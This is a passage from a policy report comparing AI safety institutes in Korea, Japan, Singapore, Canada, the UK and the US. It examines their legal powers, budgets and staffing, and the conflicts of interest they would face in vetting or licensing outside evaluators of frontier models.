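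Article 40 lets the minister investigate a suspected breach. The ministry can demand materials from a company and send its own officials into the company's offices to examine documents and other items. If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. Cooley lists refusing an inspection among the violations. Asia Business Daily reported that the draft enforcement decree allowed the ministry to skip an investigation when it already had enough evidence, or when a complaint was meant for personal gain or to obstruct officials.

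The fines are tiny for a frontier developer. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) puts the maximum at 30 million won, about $20,000. Suppose the institute's researchers suspect that a model from Quillon, the imaginary American developer, breaches Article 32. They can tell the ministry, which can ask Quillon for its risk assessments and inspect its Seoul office. But the model's weights, the test logs and the engineers who could explain them are probably in California. If the ministry orders Quillon to fix its safeguards and Quillon does nothing, it risks a fine smaller than one minute's revenue, given its annual turnover of €20 billion. Under EU law, it could be fined up to €600 million for refusing.

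The ministry has some other leverage. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, giving the ministry someone to deal with, and an order to suspend a service would hurt a company far more than a fine. But Article 40 does not provide for access to a model through a software interface, as EU law does, and it gives no role to an appointed expert. If the ministry hired Larkmoor, the imaginary biological testing firm, to read Quillon's documents, Larkmoor would see only what the officials had obtained.

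Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, attributes the act partly to the ministry's wish to extend its regulation into AI, and calls the ministry a "carrier regulator" because of its background in telecommunications. A ministry that wanted to regulate AI had little reason to give investigative powers to a research institute. The institute may still benefit, because it can ask developers for help without being the body that fines them.

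### Voluntary certificates

Article 30 covers verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness, and supports certificates that private bodies choose to offer. The minister may issue guidelines, fund research and equipment, train specialists and help small companies pay for a certificate. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, already offered one such certificate when the act passed.

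Article 30 does not require certifiers to get the ministry's approval, and it gives the institute no part in judging them. The article comes nearest to giving certificates legal weight in its rules on "high-impact" AI. The act's definition, in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), covers uses such as medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan decisions. Developers must try to have such systems certified in advance, and public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give certified products priority. The priority rule resembles the American purchasing rule for encryption products but is weaker, because an agency can consider the certified product first and then buy another. Neither rule applies to a frontier model, however dangerous the information it can provide, unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes.

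According to Park, the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, asked the South Korean government in 2025 not to make outside certification or verification mandatory, and to clarify how the ministry's investigations would work. Park writes that the government weighed such requests carefully because of its alliance with the United States and the risk of a trade dispute. An attempt to give the Korean institute a veto over evaluators would probably meet the same pressure.

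### Changes to the Korean act in 2026

The National Assembly amended the act before it took effect. Yoo (2025) reported that the changes reorganized the presidential AI committee and prepared for artificial general intelligence, but did not change the disputed rules on regulation and penalties. The government amended the enforcement decree on July 20, 2026, to fill in the details, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

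The ministry has hardly begun to enforce the act, so it is too early to know how far it would go to make a reluctant developer comply. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies that the Korean government will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has opened an early review of the act with industry, academics and civil society.

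The review seems unlikely to produce new duties. On November 6 the presidential council on AI strategy decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify the rules for business instead of adding to them. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) explains that legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, and the council wanted some consistency. However, the council favors quick legislation for dangers to life or basic rights that existing law cannot handle.

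A second exception, for defense and national security, may matter more for frontier testing. The AI Basic Act does not apply to these areas, and the council wants to consider a separate law for them. Many of the tests that governments care about most, such as whether a model can break into networks or help build a weapon, are close to national security matters. If Korea ever compels a developer to submit to testing, the power might be more likely to come from a security law. The council also created a task force on superintelligence, which must propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027.

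### Japan

Japan's government launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry. IPA has its own statute, but no act establishes the institute. Several ministries jointly steer it.

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in 2025 that is even more lenient than South Korea's. The law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (Government of Japan, 2025), has 28 articles in four chapters, which cover general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan and an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet. No chapter deals with penalties or with the institute. Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures. The government may study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance, but companies that ignore the guidance are not fined.

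Japanese companies have a reputation for following nonbinding official guidance, and a ministry can express displeasure when they don't. Still, Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining to follow guidance. Japan's institute therefore gets access to models as AISI does, with the developer's consent. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute in October 2025.

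The institute has influenced outside testers mainly by publishing advice. In 2024 it issued one guide on what to look for when evaluating AI safety and another on red-teaming. One of its working groups with industry works on conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or organization meets a standard. None of this work has created a list of approved evaluators.

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which hosts Japan's AI safety institute, already handles much of the administration of ISMAP, a program that registers cloud services and the firms that audit them. Japanese ministries normally buy cloud services from the ISMAP register, and a cloud company that wants to be listed must hire an audit firm that the program has also registered. The program rests on government decisions about its own purchasing. Japan could build a register of AI evaluators in the same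 way, using IPA's experience and the institute's technical knowledge, without a new act of parliament. Like other purchasing rules, it would reach only companies that want government customers, and only the products they sell to ministries.

### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. Public bodies had funded the centre since 2022. Singapore has no general AI law, so the institute has no statutory mandate for the role and no authority over companies, which can refuse its requests for models.

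A different part of the government works with private testers. IMDA, the agency that regulates telecommunications and media, set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop testing tools with industry. In February 2025 the two started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organizations using generative AI, including a bank and a hospital, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair worked out which failures mattered for the organization's application, such as an invented fact in a medical summary, and how to test for them. One conclusion was that testers may need to examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. That requires the kind of access that outside evaluators of frontier models also want.

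In July 2025 the pilot led to a permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which could grow into a list of approved firms. IMDA now knows which firms finish the work and find real faults. It could publish the names of those that did well, then require its own contractors to use them, and later ask Singapore's national accreditation body to take over. The first two steps would need little more than a decision by the agency, and the third would probably not need a statute either.

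This idea calls for caution because IMDA matched the firms to help everyone learn how testing works, and taking part does not show that a firm is competent. An approved list would need proficiency tests, perhaps on an application in which the organizers had planted faults. The pilot also dealt with applications. A hospital can let a tester examine its own software, but it cannot give anyone the underlying model's weights, because they belong to the developer.

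Singapore has a close precedent for a compulsory system. Since 2022, companies have needed a license under the Cybersecurity Act 2018 to sell penetration testing. Britain's CHECK scheme vets penetration testing firms without a statute, and unapproved firms can still work for any client willing to hire them. Singapore could extend licensing to AI evaluators, but only through an act of Parliament. Because so few firms can test frontier models, licensing might drive some of them to work elsewhere.

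### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of the federal department for innovation and industry (ISED). The government announced it in November 2024 and did not need an act of Parliament to create it, since the department already had the authority to spend money on research. Part of the research goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that funds academics, and part through the National Research Council, a government laboratory. The institute therefore deals with outsiders mainly as a funder. Reviewers award grants on the strength of research proposals, and a grant does not qualify the researcher to test anyone's model.

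Canada came closer than Japan or Singapore to having real power over developers. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill, Bill C-27. The act would have let the minister order a company to undergo an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the act's main duties. The minister could have let the company audit itself or required it to hire an independent auditor. In both cases the company would have paid, and the auditor would have needed qualifications set by regulation. The company would also have had to give an independent auditor any records and other help reasonably required. A senior official called the AI and Data Commissioner could have enforced the act on the minister's behalf.

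The bill therefore covered both vetting and compelled access. It was narrower than Lord Holmes's British bill because it allowed audits only when a breach was suspected. That would have made it a poor way to examine a model before release, when nobody has grounds to suspect a breach. The bill also left most details to later regulations, including the definition of the "high-impact" systems it covered. Critics objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also police it.

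Canada's Bill C-27 lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on January 6, 2025. Park writes that the bill seriously influenced the Korean act, including its use of the term "high-impact AI." Korean legislators did not adopt the bill's provision for an independent auditor. Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, took office four months after the bill lapsed and said he would not simply revive it.

Canada still has a voluntary code from 2023, under which developers of advanced generative AI are expected to have third parties audit their systems before release. Companies that sign it choose their own auditors. The Standards Council of Canada, which has a statutory mandate, accredits laboratories and certifiers and has run a pilot on AI management systems. It would be the obvious body to accredit AI evaluators, and the institute could advise it on what evaluators ought to know.

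### The four institutes compared

In 2025, all four institutes took part in a joint exercise, led by Singapore, that tested how well AI safeguards work in different languages. The participants used models whose weights are available for download, so they did not need a developer's permission. The table shows what each institute could do if it needed permission.

| | South Korea | Japan | Singapore | Canada |
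|---|---|---|---|---|
| What created it | The science ministry in 2024, with a legal basis in Article 12 since 2026 | A government decision in 2024 | A government designation in 2024 | A government decision in 2024 |
| Where it sits | ETRI, a government-funded research institute | IPA, a public agency | Nanyang Technological University | ISED, a government department |
| Power to vet evaluators | None; certification is voluntary | None; IPA helps run a register of cloud auditors | None; IMDA runs the program for testers | None; the lapsed bill left auditors' qualifications to regulations |
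| Power to compel access | None; the ministry can demand documents and enter offices | None | None | None; the lapsed bill would have let the minister order audits |
| Work with outside testers | A memorandum with 24 organizations | Guides and industry working groups | Joint testing; IMDA pairs private testers with AI users | Research grants |

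## Staff, money and independence to run a vetting scheme

AISI could probably run a small scheme for vetting outside evaluators if it moved people from model testing, but CAISI almost certainly could not at its present size. Both would also have to judge organizations they compete with, pay or recruit from, and a larger budget would not remove that conflict of interest.

### AISI's money and people

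In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published plans to give AISI £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year, then £60 million a year until 2029–30. The department said the funding would "maintain current operations," so the plan included no money for new duties, and inflation would slightly reduce its value each year.

On October 24, 2026, the government promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the Treasury spreads the money over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have about £100 million a year in total. Criteria for evaluators might count as a technical standard, but assessing applicants against them is a different kind of work.

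According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its senior staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its website. AISI has recruited them on much lower pay. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers that year often started around $300,000 (about £225,000), excluding stock. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI's recruitment among its successes and call the technical staff its most critical asset.

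The parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) warns that AISI's work has depended on access to talent, and that the government must protect it. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, an interviewee named Wallich, who helped AISI train more than 400 civil servants, says that staffing and investment in AI safety at public institutions do not grow as fast as private AI research.

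Vetting would also need administrative capacity that AISI has had little reason to build. In July 2026 the same committee of MPs asked to meet the institute. AISI took almost two months to confirm the request, then proposed a date when members would be away, according to a September 7 letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called. AISI was presumably busy, but a firm whose business depends on a certificate can't wait as easily as MPs can, and it could ask a court to order a decision.

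Ministers have not said much about capacity either. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen AISI's capacity and resources. The minister described AISI's international partnerships and gave no figures for money or staff (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### CAISSI's money and leadership

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report of November 8, 2026, carried by ABC News. AP called the center "tiny" and reported that staff have left. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors, so the real number is probably lower.

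The general federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, well below what a frontier developer offers a good engineer. The House codification bill would keep that cap on pay for the center's technical hires.

The center has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent leader in November.

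The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST did release the center's draft guidance on measuring uplift on November 24. But an accreditor has to publish its decisions and often its reasons, and staff who cannot release their own test results may not be free to announce that they have turned down an evaluator.

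Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions for current staff. Their account fits a plan that The Information reported in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes the plan, under which three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. A White House official told The Information that the move was due to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

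Reuters could not reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The White House later gave the Associated Press a statement that mentioned the Super Intelligence Force, a forthcoming report by the president's science advisers on risks, and continued American leadership, but it did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It is therefore unclear whether the three officials have moved, or who can overrule them.

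Some people think the White House connection might help by bringing the center more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings the industry dislikes. Both could happen, but the critics' worry seems more serious for vetting, because Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold back models from AISI. An evaluator that wanted to share findings with the British could reasonably wonder how the same office would view its application.

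### What vetting involves

Approving evaluators is continuing work that needs lawyers, investigators and case officers as well as people who understand models. A vetting body has to:

- write criteria, consult on them and revise them as models change
- assess each applicant's methods, staff and past work
- trace who owns the applicant, who pays it and who gives it access to models
- protect applicants' test questions and any developer's secrets
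- inspect approved firms again at intervals
- hear appeals from firms it turns down
- withdraw approval when a firm's work slips, and defend the decision in court

Larkmoor, the imaginary biological testing firm, would be harder to vet than its size suggests. An assessor would need clearance and a secure room in which to read its test questions. The assessor would also want to see Larkmoor's earlier reports, but Larkmoor may have promised the developers to keep them confidential. The vetting body would then need the developers' permission to see them, or would have to judge the firm on less evidence.

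Established bodies do this kind of work with many more people. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, has more than 200 employees and also hires outside assessors. The US accounting board that Congress created after Enron had a budget of about $385 million in 2024, more than 38 times CAISI's. By law, the board has 45 days to approve an accounting firm's completed application, refuse it or ask for more information. It can work that fast because registration is mostly a paperwork check. It spends most of its money inspecting the firms' audits afterward. The FRONTIER Act would put much more of the scrutiny at the start, since the Under Secretary would have to judge an applicant's whole plan before granting a license.

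Accreditation programs for new kinds of testers tend to start slowly and stay small. The voting-machine program started slowly and has two laboratories. The encryption program has about 20, but its government reviewers have still been a bottleneck.

The Defense Department's scheme for checking its contractors' cybersecurity is probably a better guide to what would happen with AI. A private body began organizing the assessment firms in January 2020, but the department's specialists had to inspect each firm before it could start work. The first firm passed in mid-2021, and fewer than ten had passed by the end of that year. Many companies wanted to become assessors, but there were few government specialists to inspect them.

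An AI scheme would have one advantage, which is that only a small number of firms can test frontier models at all.

### An estimate for the first year

The FRONTIER Act allows a rough estimate of the work in the 12 months after the licensing rules come out. The figures here are assumptions, not taken from the bill. Twelve firms apply, half of them have to revise their plans, and six developers count as very large. The Under Secretary licenses six firms, and three of the refused firms contest the decision. Each employee works 200 days a year on the program.

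| Task | Number | Person-days each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the plan and methods | 12 applicants | 60 | 720 |
| Visit the firm; check staff and security | 12 applicants | 20 | 240 |
| Check ties to each very large developer | 72 pairs | 3 | 216 |
| Review a revised plan | 6 applicants | 30 | 180 |
| Write the decision | 12 applicants | 12 | 144 |
| Defend a refusal | 3 cases | 60 | 180 |
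| Monitor new license holders | 6 firms | 20 | 120 |
| Guidance, expert panels and questions | 2 people all year | 200 | 400 |
| Total | | | 2,200 |

Each of the 12 applicants is paired with each of the six developers, making 72 pairs, because an applicant might be independent of one company but have ties to another. At 200 days per person, 2,200 days of work requires 11 people.

The number of staff needed depends heavily on the assumptions. With six applicants and half as many cases at every later stage, the office would need six or seven people. With 12 applicants and twice as many days per file, it would need 20. If both applications and days per file doubled, it would need 38, about as many people as CAISSI's whole budget could pay for.

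The work would also be concentrated at the start, since firms would probably apply as soon as they could. Reviewing applications, visiting firms, checking them for conflicts of interest and writing decisions take 1,500 staff days in the table. To decide every application within six months, the office would need 15 people on those tasks and two more for guidance and questions. Most of the 15 would have much less to do afterward, so it would make sense to borrow or contract them for the peak, although the Under Secretary would have to check the contractors for conflicts of interest too.

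At $250,000 each, 11 people would cost $2.75 million a year. That is a small sum for the federal government but more than a quarter of CAISSI's budget. The bill as introduced authorizes no money for licensing, and it lets the Under Secretary charge developers a fee only for registering them. The office would therefore depend on the Commerce Department's general funds or on a later appropriation, and a Congress that disliked the program could withhold its funding without repealing it.

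Specialists would be harder to find than money. The first and fourth rows of the table come to 900 days of work, or four and a half full-time people who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one. CAISSI may have people like that, but lending them to the licensing office would leave fewer to test models. AISI could spare four or five of its more than 100 people, though losing its best biologists would weaken its own work.

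The table leaves out the months spent writing rules beforehand and the incident reports that developers would file. It also leaves out the assessors' reports, which would probably arrive later. One report for each of six developers every six months would come to 12 a year. At 25 days each, reading them would take 300 days, or the work of one and a half more people.

### Judging rivals and partners

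AISI tests the same models as the evaluators it would judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it faces "growing competition" from other public bodies and American nonprofits, which presumably include METR. Developers have limited time for outsiders, so if AISI refused to approve a nonprofit, it might gain the access that the nonprofit lost. Even honest staff at AISI could find a rival's methods less convincing than their own.

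Many of the other applicants would have ties to AISI. In 2023 the taskforce that became AISI partnered with Apollo Research and ARC Evals (now METR). AISI has also awarded more than £15 million in research grants, and some recipients may work for applicants. An assessor who helped write Inspect, AISI's testing software, would probably find it easier to understand an applicant that uses Inspect than one that built its own tools.

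The AI Security Institute (AISI) works with AI developers, and has expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind under a research memorandum. Suppose an evaluator published a harsh report on a Google model, Google complained about its methods, and the evaluator's approval then came up for renewal. AISI would have to decide while its researchers were working with Google's. If it declined to renew the approval, even for good reasons, few outsiders would believe those reasons.

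Other parts of the British government have more to gain from the developers' goodwill. The Treasury's October announcement included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than three years of AISI's originally planned budget. The lab is separate from AISI, but ministers are responsible for both.

Evaluators have ties to developers beyond their need for access. Some take payment or free computing from developers, and people move between jobs at evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Barring every firm with a recent tie to a developer would exclude most of the people with inside knowledge of how frontier companies work. The EU's more flexible rules for appointed experts avoid this, but they make the Commission's decisions easier to dispute.

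Having few approved evaluators also makes it hard to withdraw approval. If the voting-machine program suspended one of its two laboratories, the other would have a monopoly. With three approved biological evaluators and six developers that must hire one, an official who found serious faults in an evaluator would be under pressure to accept a promise to improve, even if everyone involved were independent.

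### Political control

AISI's leaders also advise ministers. On September 23, 2026, the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These ties help a research institute get its findings to people who can act on them, but they would be awkward for an accreditor. A firm that lost its approval after criticizing government policy could blame AISI's ties to ministers, whether or not they affected the decision.

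The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. That seems right, but a minister has no special claim to judge whether Larkmoor's tests are sound, and may have reasons to prefer one answer.

The risk is greater in the United States. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have no protection from dismissal. If The Information's account is right, the commerce secretary already shares management of CAISSI with two White House officials. An administration could block a troublesome evaluator without openly rejecting it, by leaving the application undecided or asking for another document. Outsiders could not easily tell which of the 12 applicants in the estimate were waiting because the office was short of staff.

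### Remedies

One remedy for the conflict of interest is to have a separate accreditor make the accreditation decisions, such as UKAS in Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal. Some of the conflict would remain if AISI helped write the requirements, because it could unintentionally shape them around its own methods. AISI's staff could advise on the technical part of an application while a UKAS panel without AISI members made the decision.

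The American equivalent would be less separate. NVLAP, NIST's laboratory accreditation program, belongs to the same agency as CAISSI. A laboratory that is about to lose its accreditation appeals to NIST's director, who since July has also been CAISSI's acting head. If NVLAP rejected an evaluator on CAISSI's advice, the appeal would therefore go to the head of CAISSI. Appointing a permanent head of CAISSI or sending AI evaluators' appeals to somebody outside NIST would mostly solve this.

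A levy could solve the funding problem. Congress funds the accounting board through a compulsory fee on public companies that does not depend on inspection results. Drug companies have paid the US drug regulator fees for its reviews since 1992. The money let the regulator hire more reviewers, which cut the usual wait for approval of a new drug from about two years to about one during the 1990s. Critics say the fees have made the regulator too eager to please the companies, which negotiate its performance targets.

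If six very large developers shared the $2.75 million cost of the licensing office, each would pay about $460,000 a year. For a company at the bill's threshold of $10 billion in AI spending over three years, that is about 0.014 percent of annual AI spending. The levy should be set in law and collected from every company that meets the threshold, because a developer could threaten to withhold a voluntary contribution. Congress would have to let the office keep the money. In Britain, Parliament would probably have to approve a compulsory levy too, even if the scheme were voluntary.

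Published criteria are a much cheaper safeguard against favoritism. If firms must disclose every payment from a developer over the past two years, an applicant and its competitors can see whether officials applied the rule fairly. The vetting body could also publish the number of applications it has received and how long each has waited, which would make deliberate delay easier to spot. But requiring a method to be "adequate" leaves officials plenty of room for favoritism. Developers can also study the criteria and help their preferred evaluators meet them.

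Secondments could supply the specialists. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a US agency can borrow staff from universities, state governments and eligible nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies. The loans last up to two years and can usually be extended to four. CAISI could therefore borrow a virologist from a university, and perhaps a researcher from METR, but not an engineer from Anthropic or Scale AI.

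A METR employee on loan would be judging METR's competitors while expecting to return to METR. University scientists and national laboratory staff are better candidates, although fewer of them have tested frontier models. The vetting body could train them by having them sit in on CAISI's or AISI's own evaluations for a few months before they read any applications. That would delay the start of the scheme, and an office required to issue its first licenses within six months might decide it could not spare the time.
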